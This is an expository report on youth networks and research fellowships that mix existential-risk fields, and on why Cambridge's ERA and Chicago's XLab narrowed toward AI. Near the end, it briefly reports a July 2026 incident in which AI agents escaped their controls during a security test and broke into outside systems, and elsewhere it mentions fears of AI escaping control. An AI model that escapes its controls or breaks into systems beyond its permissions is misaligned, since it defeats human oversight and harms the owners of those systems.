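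The handbook's contributors disagree about AI itself. Arthur Duforest thinks that fears of an AI takeover are probably unfounded and distract people from harms such as the spread of distrust and the use of AI on the battlefield. In the same chapter, Ezgi Yazicioglu warns that powerful AI systems could pursue objectives that conflict with human values, which she treats as a significant existential threat. This is one of the main disputes between AI safety researchers and people in the older fields. A mixed network was well placed to debate it, but the handbook only prints the two opinions a few pages apart.

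Kinninmont and colleagues add four trends that make every risk worse: competition between great powers, disinformation, political polarisation and the weakening of international institutions. Thomson says in an interview that great-power competition is almost certainly the greatest single driver of existential risk. Only Russia and the United States have arsenals large enough to destroy civilisation, he says, and perhaps only China and the United States could produce an AI that escapes control. Russia, the United States, China and India, all nuclear-armed, account for more than 55% of carbon emissions. This is probably the best cross-field argument in the handbook, since nobody could make it with knowledge of only one field. It works less well for biology. Rebecca Donaldson, another member, points out that benchtop DNA printers could give small groups abilities that only governments once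 had.

The handbook then sets out five obstacles to action:

- States compete with one another even where all of them would gain from cooperating.
- Those who profit from present arrangements resist change. Oil and gas companies, for instance, accounted for just 1% of the world's investment in clean energy, according to a 2023 report by the International Energy Agency.
- Immediate crises take attention away from distant dangers, and voters may not reward a government for a disaster that never happened.
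- No single ministry owns a problem that crosses several of them, and international bodies that can see the whole have less power to act.
- Denial and disinformation can lead people to reject a solution that works, as some did with COVID-19 vaccines.

It proposes six kinds of remedy. "Concepts" covers new ideas and foresight, which means systematically working through several possible futures to prepare decisions, rather than predicting one outcome. "Campaigning" has to continue after governments sign an agreement, because they often fail to carry it out. "Collaborating" includes working with a rival on one danger during a conflict over something else. "Crafting institutions" turns ideas into treaties, laws and budgets, and "changing calculations" changes the incentives of companies and politicians. "Channelling technologies" uses inventions to reduce risk. For example, Jasper Götting, a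 member who works on biological threats, favours defences that work against many pathogens at once, such as disinfecting indoor air with ultraviolet light, because nobody knows which pathogen will come next.

Kinninmont and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, protecting future generations began as a concept, and campaigners then got it into laws and constitutions. People can now sue governments over it, which changes governments' incentives.

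Much of this was common knowledge in at least one field before the network existed. Climate negotiators have struggled for decades with countries that want others to pay, and pandemic specialists already spoke of a "cycle of panic and neglect". The handbook's passage on learning across fields gives only two examples, both of them other people's proposals. Thirteen small island states want a treaty against fossil fuels modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the UN Secretary-General is among the leaders who have called for an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The handbook doesn't examine whether these models would suit their new purposes.

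A few points seem to come from comparing fields. For example, climate and nuclear campaigners are divided over much the same question. Some climate campaigners want to make green business profitable, while others want a different economic system. Some nuclear campaigners try to persuade the nuclear-armed states to commit to long-term disarmament, while others support the treaty banning the weapons outright, which those states reject. According to the handbook, the more radical group may help the moderate one if pressure from the ban pushes nuclear powers to take at least some steps under the older Non-Proliferation Treaty. This idea is useful to young campaigners in either field, though the handbook gives no case in which it has worked.

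Another such point is that a remedy for one risk can make a different one worse. Jakob Gomolka, a member, argues that reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to limit warming would affect countries very unequally and could increase tension between them. A third point concerns funders, who hesitate to pay for prevention because its effect is hard to prove. People working on global health and climate have made more progress in persuading them, so nuclear organisations could ask how. The handbook also raises the question of what insurers' idea of a "protection gap", the part of a loss that no insurance covers, would mean for nuclear war, but does not answer it. The handbook mostly does the easiest of the four things Burt thought a broker could do, which is to make each group aware of the others' problems.

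Kinninmont and colleagues write, without giving figures, that the talent pool for existential and catastrophic risk has been heavily concentrated in Britain and the United States, and among younger men with a background in technology. They add that feminist scholars have written a great deal about climate change and nuclear weapons but seemingly very little about existential risk itself. Recruiting from wider Europe was one response to the geographical concentration.

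### The Emerging Voices Network

The British American Security Information Council (BASIC) launched its Emerging Voices Network in December 2020. The network is larger and more international than NEVER, with about 350 members, and BASIC's *The Emerging Voices Network (EVN)* reports that more than 60% are women or gender minorities. Members must be aged 18 to 35 or have worked in the nuclear field for less than seven years. Even specialists in other fields, such as virologists, must show that they have studied nuclear issues or take an interest in them.

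The network does most of its work in "policy cycles", in which small groups spend several months on a topic and publish recommendations. Two of these cycles, both funded by Ploughshares, aimed at "de-siloing existential threats". A silo here is a group of specialists who work apart from everyone else.

The first round began in January 2023 with five working groups. Two co-chairs in each group introduced its topic and led the drafting of a policy paper. BASIC lists the topics as the military-industrial complex, climate change, diversity in the nuclear field, racism in nuclear policy, and social justice. Only climate change is among the other three risks. The round's aim was to break down silos, mostly social ones between the people who make nuclear policy and the people who live with its effects.

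The second round came closer to cross-field exchange. In its *Call for Applications*, BASIC asked members to attend four or five monthly sessions. *De-siloing Existential Threats II* (Penrose, 2024) describes four workshops and names 23 participants in four focus groups. The first workshop was about the nuclear field's isolation. In the second, the groups learned to write scenarios from Pupul Bisht of Horizon 2045, a project that imagines a future without nuclear weapons. Each group imagined the world in 2045 and considered how existential threats would affect it. The groups then learned to map the connections between risks, and finally began to turn their notes into recommendations.

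The first focus group studied who bears the consequences when threats combine. It began with press reports that hackers linked to Russia and China had broken into Sellafield, Britain's most hazardous nuclear site, a case involving nuclear security, the environment and new technology. The group asked governments to fund research on the links between these areas, teach disarmament alongside climate and human rights, and open nuclear archives to communities harmed by mining and weapons tests. The second group considered AI and cyberattacks. It wanted humans to keep control of nuclear decisions and the UN Security Council to oversee international rules on AI. The Council seems an unpromising choice because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, can each veto its decisions.

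The other two groups worked on climate. The third worried that water shortages could inflame disputes between nuclear-armed states, above all India and Pakistan, which share the Indus. It called for emissions cuts beyond the Paris Agreement, an international disaster response force and nuclear command systems that take climate risks into account. The fourth examined the pledge by 22 countries at the 2023 UN climate conference to triple nuclear energy capacity by 2050. It recommended safe long-term storage for waste and stronger safeguards on enrichment and reprocessing, the steps in making fuel that can most easily help a weapons programme.

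Focus groups three and four disagree about nuclear power. Group three asks rich countries to help poorer ones adopt it, counting it as a renewable source, while group four asks governments to consider other kinds of energy where possible. Weighing carbon emissions against proliferation risk needs people from both fields, and it would have been the obvious subject for a fifth workshop. No group took up biology, although Penrose names pandemics and biotechnology among the threats. The recommendations are also broad. Most address "states" in general, and Kinninmont and colleagues later advised policy researchers to be much more specific about whom they are writing for.

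### What each network asked for and what lasted

The table compares the two networks, using the second de-siloing round for BASIC's.

| | NEVER | Emerging Voices Network |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | MacArthur, for two years | Ploughshares, one cycle after another |
| Commitment | Monthly meetings, with mentoring and writing for those who wanted them | Four or five monthly sessions and a joint set of recommendations |
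| Mix of fields | Members from all four | Nuclear specialists, studying climate and AI |
| Access to officials | Senior mentors, speakers and interviews | Mostly through published reports |
| Activity in 2026 | Commentaries and a podcast under the old name | A new report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

Both networks work mainly online, which saves their members the cost of travel, but they depend on people who can give their time. In February 2026 BASIC's network joined a UN consultation in which young people described how they had entered disarmament work. BASIC's *The EVN Joins the Global Youth Consultation on Disarmament Issues* reports strong criticism of unpaid posts, which only people with savings or family support can afford to take. A monthly meeting takes far less time than an unpaid internship, but someone with two jobs may still have to miss it.

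The NEVER network was better at mixing fields, simply because of whom it admitted. It also had more personal access to officials. For the handbook, members interviewed Nils Schmid, a member of the German parliament, and Alexander Kmentt, who directs disarmament policy at the Austrian foreign ministry. An interview gives a young analyst a reason to question somebody powerful at length, which sitting in an audience rarely does. BASIC relied more on sending out documents. According to BASIC's *Policy Paper Launch Event*, the keynote speaker at the online launch of the 2024 report that September was the director of programmes at Ploughshares, which had paid for the report.

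At least four people belong to both networks, including Joel Christoph, an economist who sits on the board of BASIC's network. They can carry ideas between the think tanks, but the overlap may also mean that both recruit from the same small group of well-connected young people.

After the MacArthur grant, the European Leadership Network looked for new partners to pay for more mentoring. It was still adding material to its NEVER page in 2026, but by then little of it concerned all four risks. Christoph wrote in April about Europe's role in the Indo-Pacific, and other contributors discussed NATO's summit in Ankara. The podcast returned with an episode on AI and nuclear weapons, hosted by one of the think tank's directors. The page has no mention of a second group of members.

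BASIC's network stayed more active because Ploughshares continued to fund it. The network published a collection on reducing nuclear harm in June 2025 and started another cycle that October. BASIC offered 28 places in four groups for the new cycle and promised to give the results to delegates at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (*Applications Open for the Latest Emerging Voices Network (EVN)*, 2025).

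The method became more systematic after 2024. In BASIC's *Envisioning Future Pathways for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026), Penrose describes the five workshops. Each group first drew a "futures wheel", a diagram that works outwards from a change to its immediate and then its later consequences. Members used the wheels to write one favourable and one unfavourable story about the treaty up to 2050. They looked for where the stories diverged, planned backwards from each ending, and put the necessary decisions on a timeline. In the last workshop, a member who had attended a UN youth forum taught the others to write recommendations that an official could act on.

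The subject, however, was again purely nuclear. In one group's unfavourable story, AI makes weapons easier to design and gives governments an excuse to strike first. The report launched online on 21 May, a day before the conference was due to close, so delegates who first saw it then had almost no time to use it.

After both cross-field projects ended, the host organisations continued their existing work, on nuclear policy at BASIC and on European security at the European Leadership Network. This isn't surprising, since neither think tank employs many climate scientists or virologists who would have wanted the exchange to continue.

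### A dialogue between generations

A third form brings together people of different ages instead of different fields. In October 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and The Elders, a group that Nelson Mandela founded for former presidents and other public figures, announced a dialogue on biological risk. NTI chose ten early-career experts from nine countries to meet members of The Elders and other experienced leaders. The ten include a hospital doctor, a project officer at the World Organisation for Animal Health and researchers in pandemic science. The agenda covers gaps in pandemic preparedness and how to get the benefits of new technologies, including AI, without making misuse easier.

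Nobody in the group has a nuclear or climate post, so the dialogue links only biology and AI. It does offer direct contact with people who have led governments through crises, which most members of the two networks did not get. But more than 200 people applied for the ten places, and an online network could have taken most of those turned away at little extra cost.

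## Why did some research fellowships covering several risks turn towards AI?

A research fellowship pays people to spend a whole summer on one project, so fellows from different fields see far more of each other than members of a policy network, which takes a few hours a month. Universities in Cambridge, Chicago and Stanford have hosted fellowships that mixed these fields. By 2026 the main Cambridge programme accepted only AI projects, and Chicago's accepted only AI and nuclear security. Stanford's still invited work on all four risks.

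### The 2023 fellowship in Cambridge

The Cambridge fellowship began in 2021 as part of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), a university project. Nandini Shiralkar, a student at Trinity College, founded it. In December 2022 she moved it to a new non-profit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA). Her post *Announcing ERA* (2022) explains that the name changed because people kept confusing CERI with SERI, CHERI, BERI and LERI. More than 60% of the 2022 fellows were undergraduates.

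The 2023 programme lasted eight weeks. Fellows received pay and free accommodation, and each carried out an individual project with help from two people. A mentor, usually a senior researcher in the subject, advised on the research. A research manager employed by ERA refined the proposal beforehand, found the mentor and met the fellow for about an hour every week. ERA notes that some fellows thought these managers were too junior, though most rated them highly.

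AI was already the most popular subject among applicants. *Hiring Retrospective* (OscarD, 2023) counts 631 applications from 556 people. The two AI streams, governance and technical safety, drew 294 applications, compared with 100 for climate, 96 for biosecurity and 51 for nuclear risk. ERA had planned about 20 places, with three or four fellows in each subject, but liked the applications enough to accept 31 people. Some of them worked remotely because ERA couldn't house them.

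ERA's later review of the programme mentions 24 researchers, while Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023) says that 31 came to Cambridge. Thirty-one is the number of fellows accepted. The figure of 24 probably excludes those who were remote, but it could be a mistake, since the 2022 programme had 24 places.

The fellowship opened with two days of talks for all fellows, mostly by researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The talks covered the field's main concepts, its history and ethics, governance, foresight and how to review a literature. Fellows who had never worked explicitly on existential risk gained the most. A few changed their research questions as a result.

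ERA counts 34 speaker events over the eight weeks, including the introductory talks and a day trip to Oxford, but its list has 33 sessions. Of these, eight dealt with AI (one jointly with biosecurity), three with climate, three with biosecurity alone and two with nuclear weapons. The rest were about existential risk in general, research skills or careers. A fellow studying neural networks could hear Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START treaty for the United States, talk about difficult negotiations.

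### How fellows from different fields came to talk

In ERA's review, Gideon Futerman and Shiralkar rated their confidence in each explanation and were most confident about the reading and discussion groups. One group, led by an outside facilitator, covered existential risk as a whole, and others covered AI, nuclear weapons and catastrophic biological risks. ERA bought dinner for fellows who organised their own groups. Anyone could join any group, and people from several fields came to almost all of them.

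Futerman and Shiralkar had medium confidence that the opening talks made disagreement feel acceptable. The speakers openly contradicted each other on basic questions. Some belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to find ways to do the most good with limited resources, and others criticised it. ERA also wrote to fellows that it had no official position on most issues and that nobody had to agree with the speakers. The organisers were less sure that holding events on every risk had given the fields more equal status.

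Some fellows said the best part of having a research manager was informal conversation about their own field or existential risk in general. Many considered contact with the other fellows the most important part of the programme.

The shared programme was less useful to fellows with narrow projects. By its own account, ERA taught research methods "rather unsuccessfully", partly because a mathematical AI project and a study of treaties need different skills. So fellows rated their gains in research skills lower than their gains in knowledge. As the summer went on, they also wanted more time for their own work, and most of the networking events ERA had planned for the later weeks didn't happen.

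All of this comes from the organisers and from fellows who answered their survey, so it is better evidence of what people enjoyed than of what they learned from other fields.

### Projects that crossed fields

ERA's alumni stories include a few projects that applied knowledge from one subject to another. Ximena, who had studied geography and disaster risk, examined whether concepts from disaster research could help existential-risk researchers. Ximena found that existential-risk researchers think overwhelmingly about the hazard, such as the eruption or the pathogen, whereas disaster researchers pay more attention to who is vulnerable to it and why. This matters in practice because a society can often reduce its vulnerability to a hazard it can't prevent.

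Another fellow, Charlie, looked at earlier successful protests, particularly those against genetically modified crops, to find out whether protesters could slow down AI. The lessons from those protests may not fully apply. Shoppers could refuse to buy modified food and supermarkets could refuse to stock it, but it's much harder to boycott an AI model that an employer or a government has already built into its systems.

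Claire came from climate policy. She had studied environmental policy and some machine learning at Princeton, and represented the university at the 2022 UN climate conference. In Cambridge she used her knowledge of environmental agreements to study what the United Nations could do about AI, and co-wrote a report on this with people from the UN University and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance.

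Ximena and Claire already had most of the relevant knowledge. The fellowship gave them time, a mentor and an audience, but ERA doesn't describe either of them learning a method from a fellow who worked on another risk. A programme devoted to AI would probably have admitted Claire. Ximena's project is harder to imagine in a specialised fellowship, because it concerned how people think about all existential risks.

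### ERA drops biosecurity, climate and nuclear work

In early 2024 ERA invited applications for that summer's fellowship under the name ERA:AI. ERA said in a footnote that previous years had also covered biosecurity, climate change, nuclear war and general topics, and that it would now concentrate on "an increasingly capable emerging technology". It suggested that people interested in other risks apply to Chicago.

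Moritz von Knebel, formerly ERA's research manager for AI governance, publicly asked what had changed, since AI was already becoming more capable in 2023. After ERA replied, a former research manager for climate change joined the discussion. Both had been fellows, and neither was hostile to AI safety. Von Knebel said he was proud of what the AI fellows he had managed had gone on to do.

The first reason ERA gave was local expertise. Cambridge has the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and had an AI safety laboratory in its engineering department, and ERA shared its office with the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. Von Knebel replied that much of this had been there for years, so it couldn't explain a change in 2024. He added that, by the same logic, the nearby Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was a reason to cover many risks. The climate manager thought that London might suit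 AI governance better and that Cambridge's real advantage was its history of collaboration across risks. The critics seem right. Having good AI researchers nearby is a reason to run an AI stream, but ERA had found speakers and mentors for the other streams only a year earlier.

ERA also cited the success of its alumni as a reason, noting that four of the six people in its published stories were still working on AI safety. This is very weak evidence. When ERA published the stories, it warned readers not to treat them as a representative sample or as proof of its impact. All four had already worked on AI as fellows, so it isn't surprising that they continued. The stories also don't suggest that ERA had done less for people in other fields. Sarah, a nuclear fellow, was later invited to join a research project on reducing nuclear risk, and said this would have been very unlikely without the fellowship.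 Iyngkarran, an AI fellow, said much the same about his job.

The former managers also questioned the comparison because the groups differed in seniority and size. Von Knebel recalled that there were many more AI fellows and that they were significantly more senior on average, some with several years of work experience. According to the climate manager, the fellowship had only ever had seven climate fellows, five of them in 2023, and only about three had been available for work for more than three months since finishing. That was too few to judge a climate stream by their job searches.

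ERA's best argument was that people early in their careers could make a difference in AI organisations, and that this looked harder in established fields such as nuclear policy and climate. The climate manager mostly agreed, because AI safety had more openings for talented junior people to do work that clearly concerned existential risk. This fits the growth in AI safety funding and the losses in nuclear philanthropy over the same years.

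But more job openings don't necessarily give a fellowship a larger counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. The climate manager suspected that many AI fellows would have found similar posts anyway, and knew of rejected applicants who had done roughly that. In other cases the fellow may have been only slightly better than the person who would otherwise have got the job. Fellows in some of the other streams had less background in existential risk, so the programme might have changed their plans more, or achieved nothing.

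*Existential Risk Alliance Summer Research Fellowship* (Futerman, 2023) invited readers of a geoengineering mailing list to apply to ERA's climate stream. Some of them probably had no plans to work on existential risk.

Neither side had the data to settle the question. OscarD says ERA decided not to ask applicants what they would do if rejected, because that would have rewarded anyone who made their alternatives sound bad. It could have followed up with the applicants it rejected, many of whom must have been almost as good as those it accepted.

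The climate manager concluded that the jobs argument favoured the switch on balance, "but by no margin am I sure of this", which seems about right. The jobs argument is the only strong reason ERA gave, and it supports giving AI most of the places more clearly than giving it all of them. With 294 applications for the AI streams in 2023, ERA could have filled a cohort with strong AI candidates, but those candidates were also the most likely to get into another programme.

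ERA's public reasons didn't include money, though its grants changed in the same period. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended these grants. Good Ventures is the foundation of Coefficient's main donors, and its page *Existential Risk Alliance* records $822,620 in January 2023 for a student fellowship "about existential risks". A year later, Good Ventures recorded about $1.02 million for a fellowship "focused on reducing risks from advanced AI". Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* then describes a grant of about $2.34 million for two AI fellowships and a conference. ERA may have decided on AI and then asked for money to support it, or it may have known what its funder would prefer. The grant records fit either account, but they do show that ERA didn't lose money by narrowing the programme.

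### Fellows who moved to AI on their own

Some people from the other streams were already moving into AI. The climate manager said that 75% of the 2022 fellows in one non-AI stream had jobs or doctoral offers in projects on AI risk, about the same rate as among that year's AI fellows.

The manager didn't name the stream, but it was probably the nuclear one. *CERI Research Symposium Presentations* (Aldred, 2022) lists talks by the 2022 fellows, four of whom worked on nuclear risk, six on biological risk, two on climate and three on miscellaneous topics. Only the group of four could give exactly 75%, which would be three people if the list is complete. Two of the four nuclear fellows had been studying how new technology affects nuclear weapons, one of them through machine learning in command systems, so moving to AI would have been a small change for them.

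Fellows' opinions shifted in the same direction. In 2022, fellows in the Cambridge, Stanford and Swiss summer programmes ranked the greatest existential risks before and after taking part. AI came first both times, and climate change dropped in the ranking. Many fellows skipped one of the surveys, so the two rankings don't come from quite the same people.

A mixed fellowship may have encouraged these moves by introducing nuclear and climate fellows to people who worked on AI. The fellowship may also have had little to do with the moves, since AI was in the news all year and the jobs were in AI. OscarD mentions that some fellows in 2023 already hoped to work on a different risk from the one they had been accepted for. Von Knebel's 2022 project was about how governments can take future generations into account, and by 2024 he described his change of focus as somewhat radical.

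Whether this counts as success depends on the programme's purpose. If it is to reduce existential risk in general, and AI is the most urgent danger, a nuclear fellow who moves to AI has learned something useful. A nuclear organisation that has just lost its largest funder will not consider the move a success, especially if the fellow was one of four.

### Chicago narrows in stages

The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) grew out of a narrow programme. *The Chicago School of Existential Risk (CSXR)*, a page from the student effective altruism group UChicago EA, describes a 12-week summer fellowship on AI and biosecurity. The laboratory widened its range of subjects before narrowing it again.

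| Summer | Subjects in XLab's call for applications |
|---|---|
| 2023 | AI governance, technical AI safety, biosecurity, extreme climate change, nuclear safety |
| 2024 and 2025 | AI, natural and engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, and "risk multipliers" such as migration caused by climate change |
| 2026 | AI safety and security, nuclear security, or the overlap between them |

AI had an advantage even in 2023, the fellowship's broadest year. XLab's *Applications open! UChicago Existential Risk Laboratory’s 2023 Summer Research Fellowship* offered 10 to 20 places and reserved at least half for AI, leaving perhaps five to ten for the other three risks. The University of Chicago's *Existential Risk Laboratory’s 2024 Summer Research Fellowship* included climate only as something that makes other dangers worse. The 2025 description was almost the same, and the 2026 list left out both biology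 and climate.

XLab justified its new scope partly by arguing that AI safety is young enough for a hard-working junior researcher to reach the limits of current knowledge within months. It also said that very few people understand both AI and nuclear security, and that nuclear specialists have neglected what happens after a weapon explodes, including nuclear winter and civil defence. These reasons are more convincing than ERA's because they concern work that isn't getting done. But the point about neglect could also apply to biology, since few people know both machine learning and virology. And anyone who studies nuclear winter needs climate science, which colleagues in a mixed cohort used to supply.

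XLab also changed whom it wanted to recruit. In 2023 it welcomed students with any amount of previous exposure to existential risk. By 2026 its ideal applicant had shown commitment to a career in AI safety or nuclear security and knew the field's open questions. Such applicants will probably produce better papers, but they are also more likely to have stayed in the field without XLab's help. The climate manager raised the same doubt about ERA's AI fellows.

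XLab's funding followed a similar course to ERA's. Open Philanthropy's *University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program 2024* records a grant of $301,800 for a fellowship on reducing existential risks in general. The next grants, made in May 2025, totalled $380,800 and came through a call for work on the risks of transformative AI, according to Good Ventures' *University of Chicago*. XLab had already advertised its 2025 fellowship by then, so 2026 was the first summer it planned after the AI grants. The funder can't have dictated everything, though, because XLab kept nuclear security as a topic.

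### Stanford stays broad

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's 2026 fellowship accepted technical, policy and philosophical projects on subjects such as nuclear war, pandemics, AI and climate change. It paid students $8,000 for ten weeks on campus. They worked with a mentor, attended weekly seminars and presented a poster at the end. Stanford's application system showed 164 active applications.

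Covering several risks is probably easier for Stanford's fellowship than for the others. It takes only Stanford students, so it doesn't have to compete with AI safety programmes for applicants from around the world. It also belongs to the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation, which has worked on nuclear weapons for decades, and mentors in most subjects are already on campus. A student who becomes interested in biosecurity over the summer can take courses in it that autumn, whether or not any organisation is hiring.

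A fellowship that invites applications on several risks can still end up with fellows who work mostly on AI. If nearly all of Stanford's successful applicants in 2026 proposed AI projects, its fellows may have been no more varied than Chicago's.

### Mixing within narrower limits

ERA returned to biology in a more limited way in 2026. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* invited applications for an eight-week programme on biological risks that AI may increase, run with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub from January to March. ERA sought people from biology, public health, policy and machine learning. Possible projects included tests of whether AI models have dangerous biological abilities, and early-warning systems for outbreaks. A second, ten-week round began in July. According to EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* (2026), this round ran alongside the AI fellowship,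 with social events for both groups.

The design avoids one weakness of the 2023 programme. A biologist and a machine-learning engineer who both study AI-enabled pathogens have an obvious reason to talk, so they don't need to look for an analogy between their fields. Fellows could also choose group projects, the kind of joint work that Wang and Soule's findings support. The drawback is that ERA's programmes now cover biology only where it overlaps with AI. Someone who wants to improve ventilation against ordinary flu, or to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, would have to make their project about AI or apply elsewhere.

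The main fellowship also still mixes people, but by discipline. For the ten-week round starting in January 2027, ERA offers tracks in governance, technical safety and technical governance, which includes topics such as how a regulator could verify what a data centre is doing. ERA says too few researchers can work on both technical and policy questions. It also argues that the next two or three years could be critical, and cites an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped their controls during a security test and broke into outside systems. This urgency is a stronger reason to concentrate on AI than any ERA gave in 2024. If the critical period is that short, it makes little sense to give a place to a climate fellow who might contribute in ten years.

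### Specialise or mix?

One reason to specialise is that eight or ten weeks is barely enough to finish one project, and a common programme takes hours away from it. Specialised fellowships can also teach methods that every fellow will use. They give each fellow more colleagues who can find mistakes in the work, whereas ERA's original plan for 2023 put only three or four people in each subject. Selection is easier as well. ERA couldn't compare scores between its streams, so it divided the places by a subjective judgement of how good the applications were.

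Mixed fellowships suit people who haven't yet chosen a risk to work on. An undergraduate who has read only about AI can't make an informed choice between AI and biosecurity, but can learn about both by working beside people from each field, without committing to much more than a summer. Mixing also helps with questions that belong to no single field, such as Ximena's, and makes it somewhat less likely that a whole group will share the same mistaken assumption. The climate manager remembered that ERA's events in 2023, most of them not about AI, were well attended by people from every stream.

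Fellows can get much of the benefit without all being in the same fellowship. ERA let a Latin American group and another research programme join its introductory talks in 2023, and some fellows from Chicago and Switzerland attended later sessions. The talks seemed no worse with more people, and the remote ones cost almost nothing. Specialised fellowships on AI, biology, nuclear weapons and climate could share an introduction and a weekly speaker while keeping their own mentors and training. They would lose the chance conversations that happen when people from different fields work in the same building. The biology, nuclear and climate fellowships would also need funding.

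## How have nuclear organisations brought in people and methods from other fields?

The fellowships in Cambridge, Chicago and Stanford invited people from several fields to work side by side. Earlier, nuclear funders had instead kept the nuclear field at the centre and asked outsiders to help it. In 2014 five American funders (MacArthur, Hewlett, Skoll, Ploughshares and Carnegie Corporation of New York) set up N Square as a two-year pilot. They respected what nuclear specialists had achieved over the decades but thought the field was "small, siloed, and shrinking", according to N Square's *After Eight* (2023), a review of its first eight years. One funder recalled that they had agreed not to set specific targets because they didn't know what innovation would look like. The lack of targets later made it hard to tell whether the experiment had worked.

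### From small grants to a fellowship

For its first two years, N Square mainly used its funders' money to give small grants for ideas that a large foundation might have found too speculative. Its staff came to feel that they were paying for one-off events without changing the field's habits. They also published a guide that divided nuclear work into verbs, such as detect, verify, negotiate and educate, so that a data scientist or a game designer could see where their skills might fit. Some of its keenest readers turned out to be political scientists and engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American warheads.

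N Square then ran a small trial of a fellowship, bringing 50 people to Santa Fe, New Mexico, for a week called Disruptive Futures. The group included staff from the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories, supporters and critics of nuclear deterrence, financiers and artists. The Association of Professional Futurists gave the event an award in 2017, and N Square took its success as evidence that a regular fellowship would work. The award is rather weak evidence of that, since it mostly shows that other futurists admired the design.

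To find outsiders quickly, N Square went to existing networks, including the TED conferences, Games for Change, and Hollywood, Health & Society (a university programme that advises screenwriters). This saved money but also determined what kind of outsider would come. Such networks are full of technologists, designers and film-makers, and a virologist or climate scientist would have been much harder to find there.

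By March 2023 N Square had admitted 122 fellows in six cohorts, each lasting about nine months.

| Cohort | Year | What the fellows worked on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2018 | New partnerships, early warning, verification and public attention |
| 2 | 2019 | Teaching, art, attitudes to the weapons and disinformation |
| 3 | 2020 | Reaching new audiences, storytelling and new forms of action |
| 4 | 2021 | The nuclear field's own culture and management, with fellows almost entirely from nuclear non-profits |
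| 5 | 2022 | About a dozen ideas from earlier cohorts, with grants and technical help |
| 6 | 2023 | Life on Earth 70 years ahead, with nuclear weapons as one of several linked threats |

The fourth cohort drew on more than 70 interviews N Square had held with nuclear professionals from 2019 onwards. Many interviewees described organisations that guarded their work and competed for the same funding. The sixth cohort was the first to devote much of its work to other existential threats.

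### Discover, define, do

All the fellows learned the same three-step process, which N Square developed with The Nucleus Group, a partner that works on framing and messaging. In the "discover" step, they looked at how people inside and outside the nuclear field had handled similar problems, and at what the eventual users of a solution would need. In the "define" step, they used their findings to restate the problem. In the "do" step, they brainstormed solutions, built rough versions, tested them with users and revised them. N Square told fellows to expect early versions to fail, and to find out why before putting much into them.

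Telling the fellows to look for similar problems elsewhere gives them the kind of hint that most of the students in Gick and Holyoak's experiments needed. The fellows still have to judge whether the similarity is real.

The process could change the question a team set out to answer. In the first cohort, nuclear experts and industrial designers worked together on verification, meaning how inspectors check that a country is keeping an agreement. They concluded that newcomers would be more useful if specialists described the technical problems in language that outsiders could follow. N Square presented this idea at an IAEA safeguards symposium in 2018. A team of engineers alone would probably have proposed a better sensor. However, designers may tend to treat problems as communication problems, and plainer language doesn't help an inspector find hidden material.

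The first three cohorts produced nearly two dozen prototypes. N Square says the main purpose was to give nuclear professionals practice in working with others, rather than to produce successful prototypes. That is reasonable for a training programme, but it is easier to check what became of a project than whether people's habits changed. Two of the projects can be traced from idea to result.

Datayo began as a plan for a shared online platform where people could use publicly available data to detect security threats without relying on a government's intelligence service. The Skoll Foundation and Carnegie gave $50,000 in seed money, apparently each, because the One Earth Future Foundation then matched it with $100,000. Open Nuclear Network, an organisation in Vienna, took the platform on, giving it a permanent home, which most prototypes never find. N Square gives no example of a threat that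 Datayo's users detected.

The other project came from Daron Murphy of the creative agency ART NOT WAR, who came across N Square at a storytelling event in Los Angeles and joined the second cohort. With Lindsey Harper, of the campaign group Georgia WAND, he planned an online campaign about Americans harmed by nuclear weapons, called "From the Bomb to Burke County". Burke County lies across the river from a plant that made plutonium for warheads. N Square supported the idea again in the fifth cohort, and it became part of a larger campaign of eight short videos, which had more than 2 million views. A comedy series from the first cohort, in which nuclear experts told stories while getting drunk, had nearly 40,000 views. Neither figure measures whether viewers changed their minds or did anything afterwards.

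The clearest example of N Square bringing in a technical method from outside the nuclear field began at a conference. In 2017 it paid for Cindy Vestergaard, a safeguards specialist at the Stimson Center in Washington, to attend PopTech, a meeting about technology and culture. There she met the head of a training company and learned about blockchain, a shared record that several parties keep copies of so that none can alter it unnoticed. She and five colleagues took the company's course, and she was later part of the team that built SLAFKA, the first prototype to use blockchain for a country's nuclear material accounts. N Square acted as a broker in Burt's sense, and the introduction led to a new tool.

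Some outsiders also stayed in the nuclear field. Danielle McLaughlin was a corporate lawyer before her fellowship and afterwards worked full-time on nuclear and related projects. Tom Weis, a design professor, founded a firm to meet demand from nuclear organisations and government agencies.

### What N Square says it got wrong

In its 2023 review, N Square devotes a chapter to its own mistakes, which is unusually frank for a document that funders would read. The most damaging admission is that several years earlier, its staff and funders had decided to stop paying outsiders to evaluate its work as it went along. They then had to rely on anecdotes and surveys. The funders had also declined to set targets at the start, so there was no agreed way to judge whether the work had succeeded.

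Its second mistake was to leave too little time for what came after each carefully planned programme. One mid-career nuclear professional said that support "seemed to disappear at the end" and suggested a year of smaller activities to help projects along. Members of the fourth cohort asked for specific help after their programme and got only some of it. Another respondent had given expert advice to people from other fields working on nuclear issues, and rarely heard what came of it. Experts who never learn the results may be less willing to help outsiders again.

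N Square also struggled to decide how often people should meet in person. Its staff and fellows believed that in-person workshops built stronger relationships. But the expense of travel limited who could come from abroad, and some people had to be at home in the mornings and evenings. N Square spent its limited money on a better online platform and conceded that it hadn't found the right balance.

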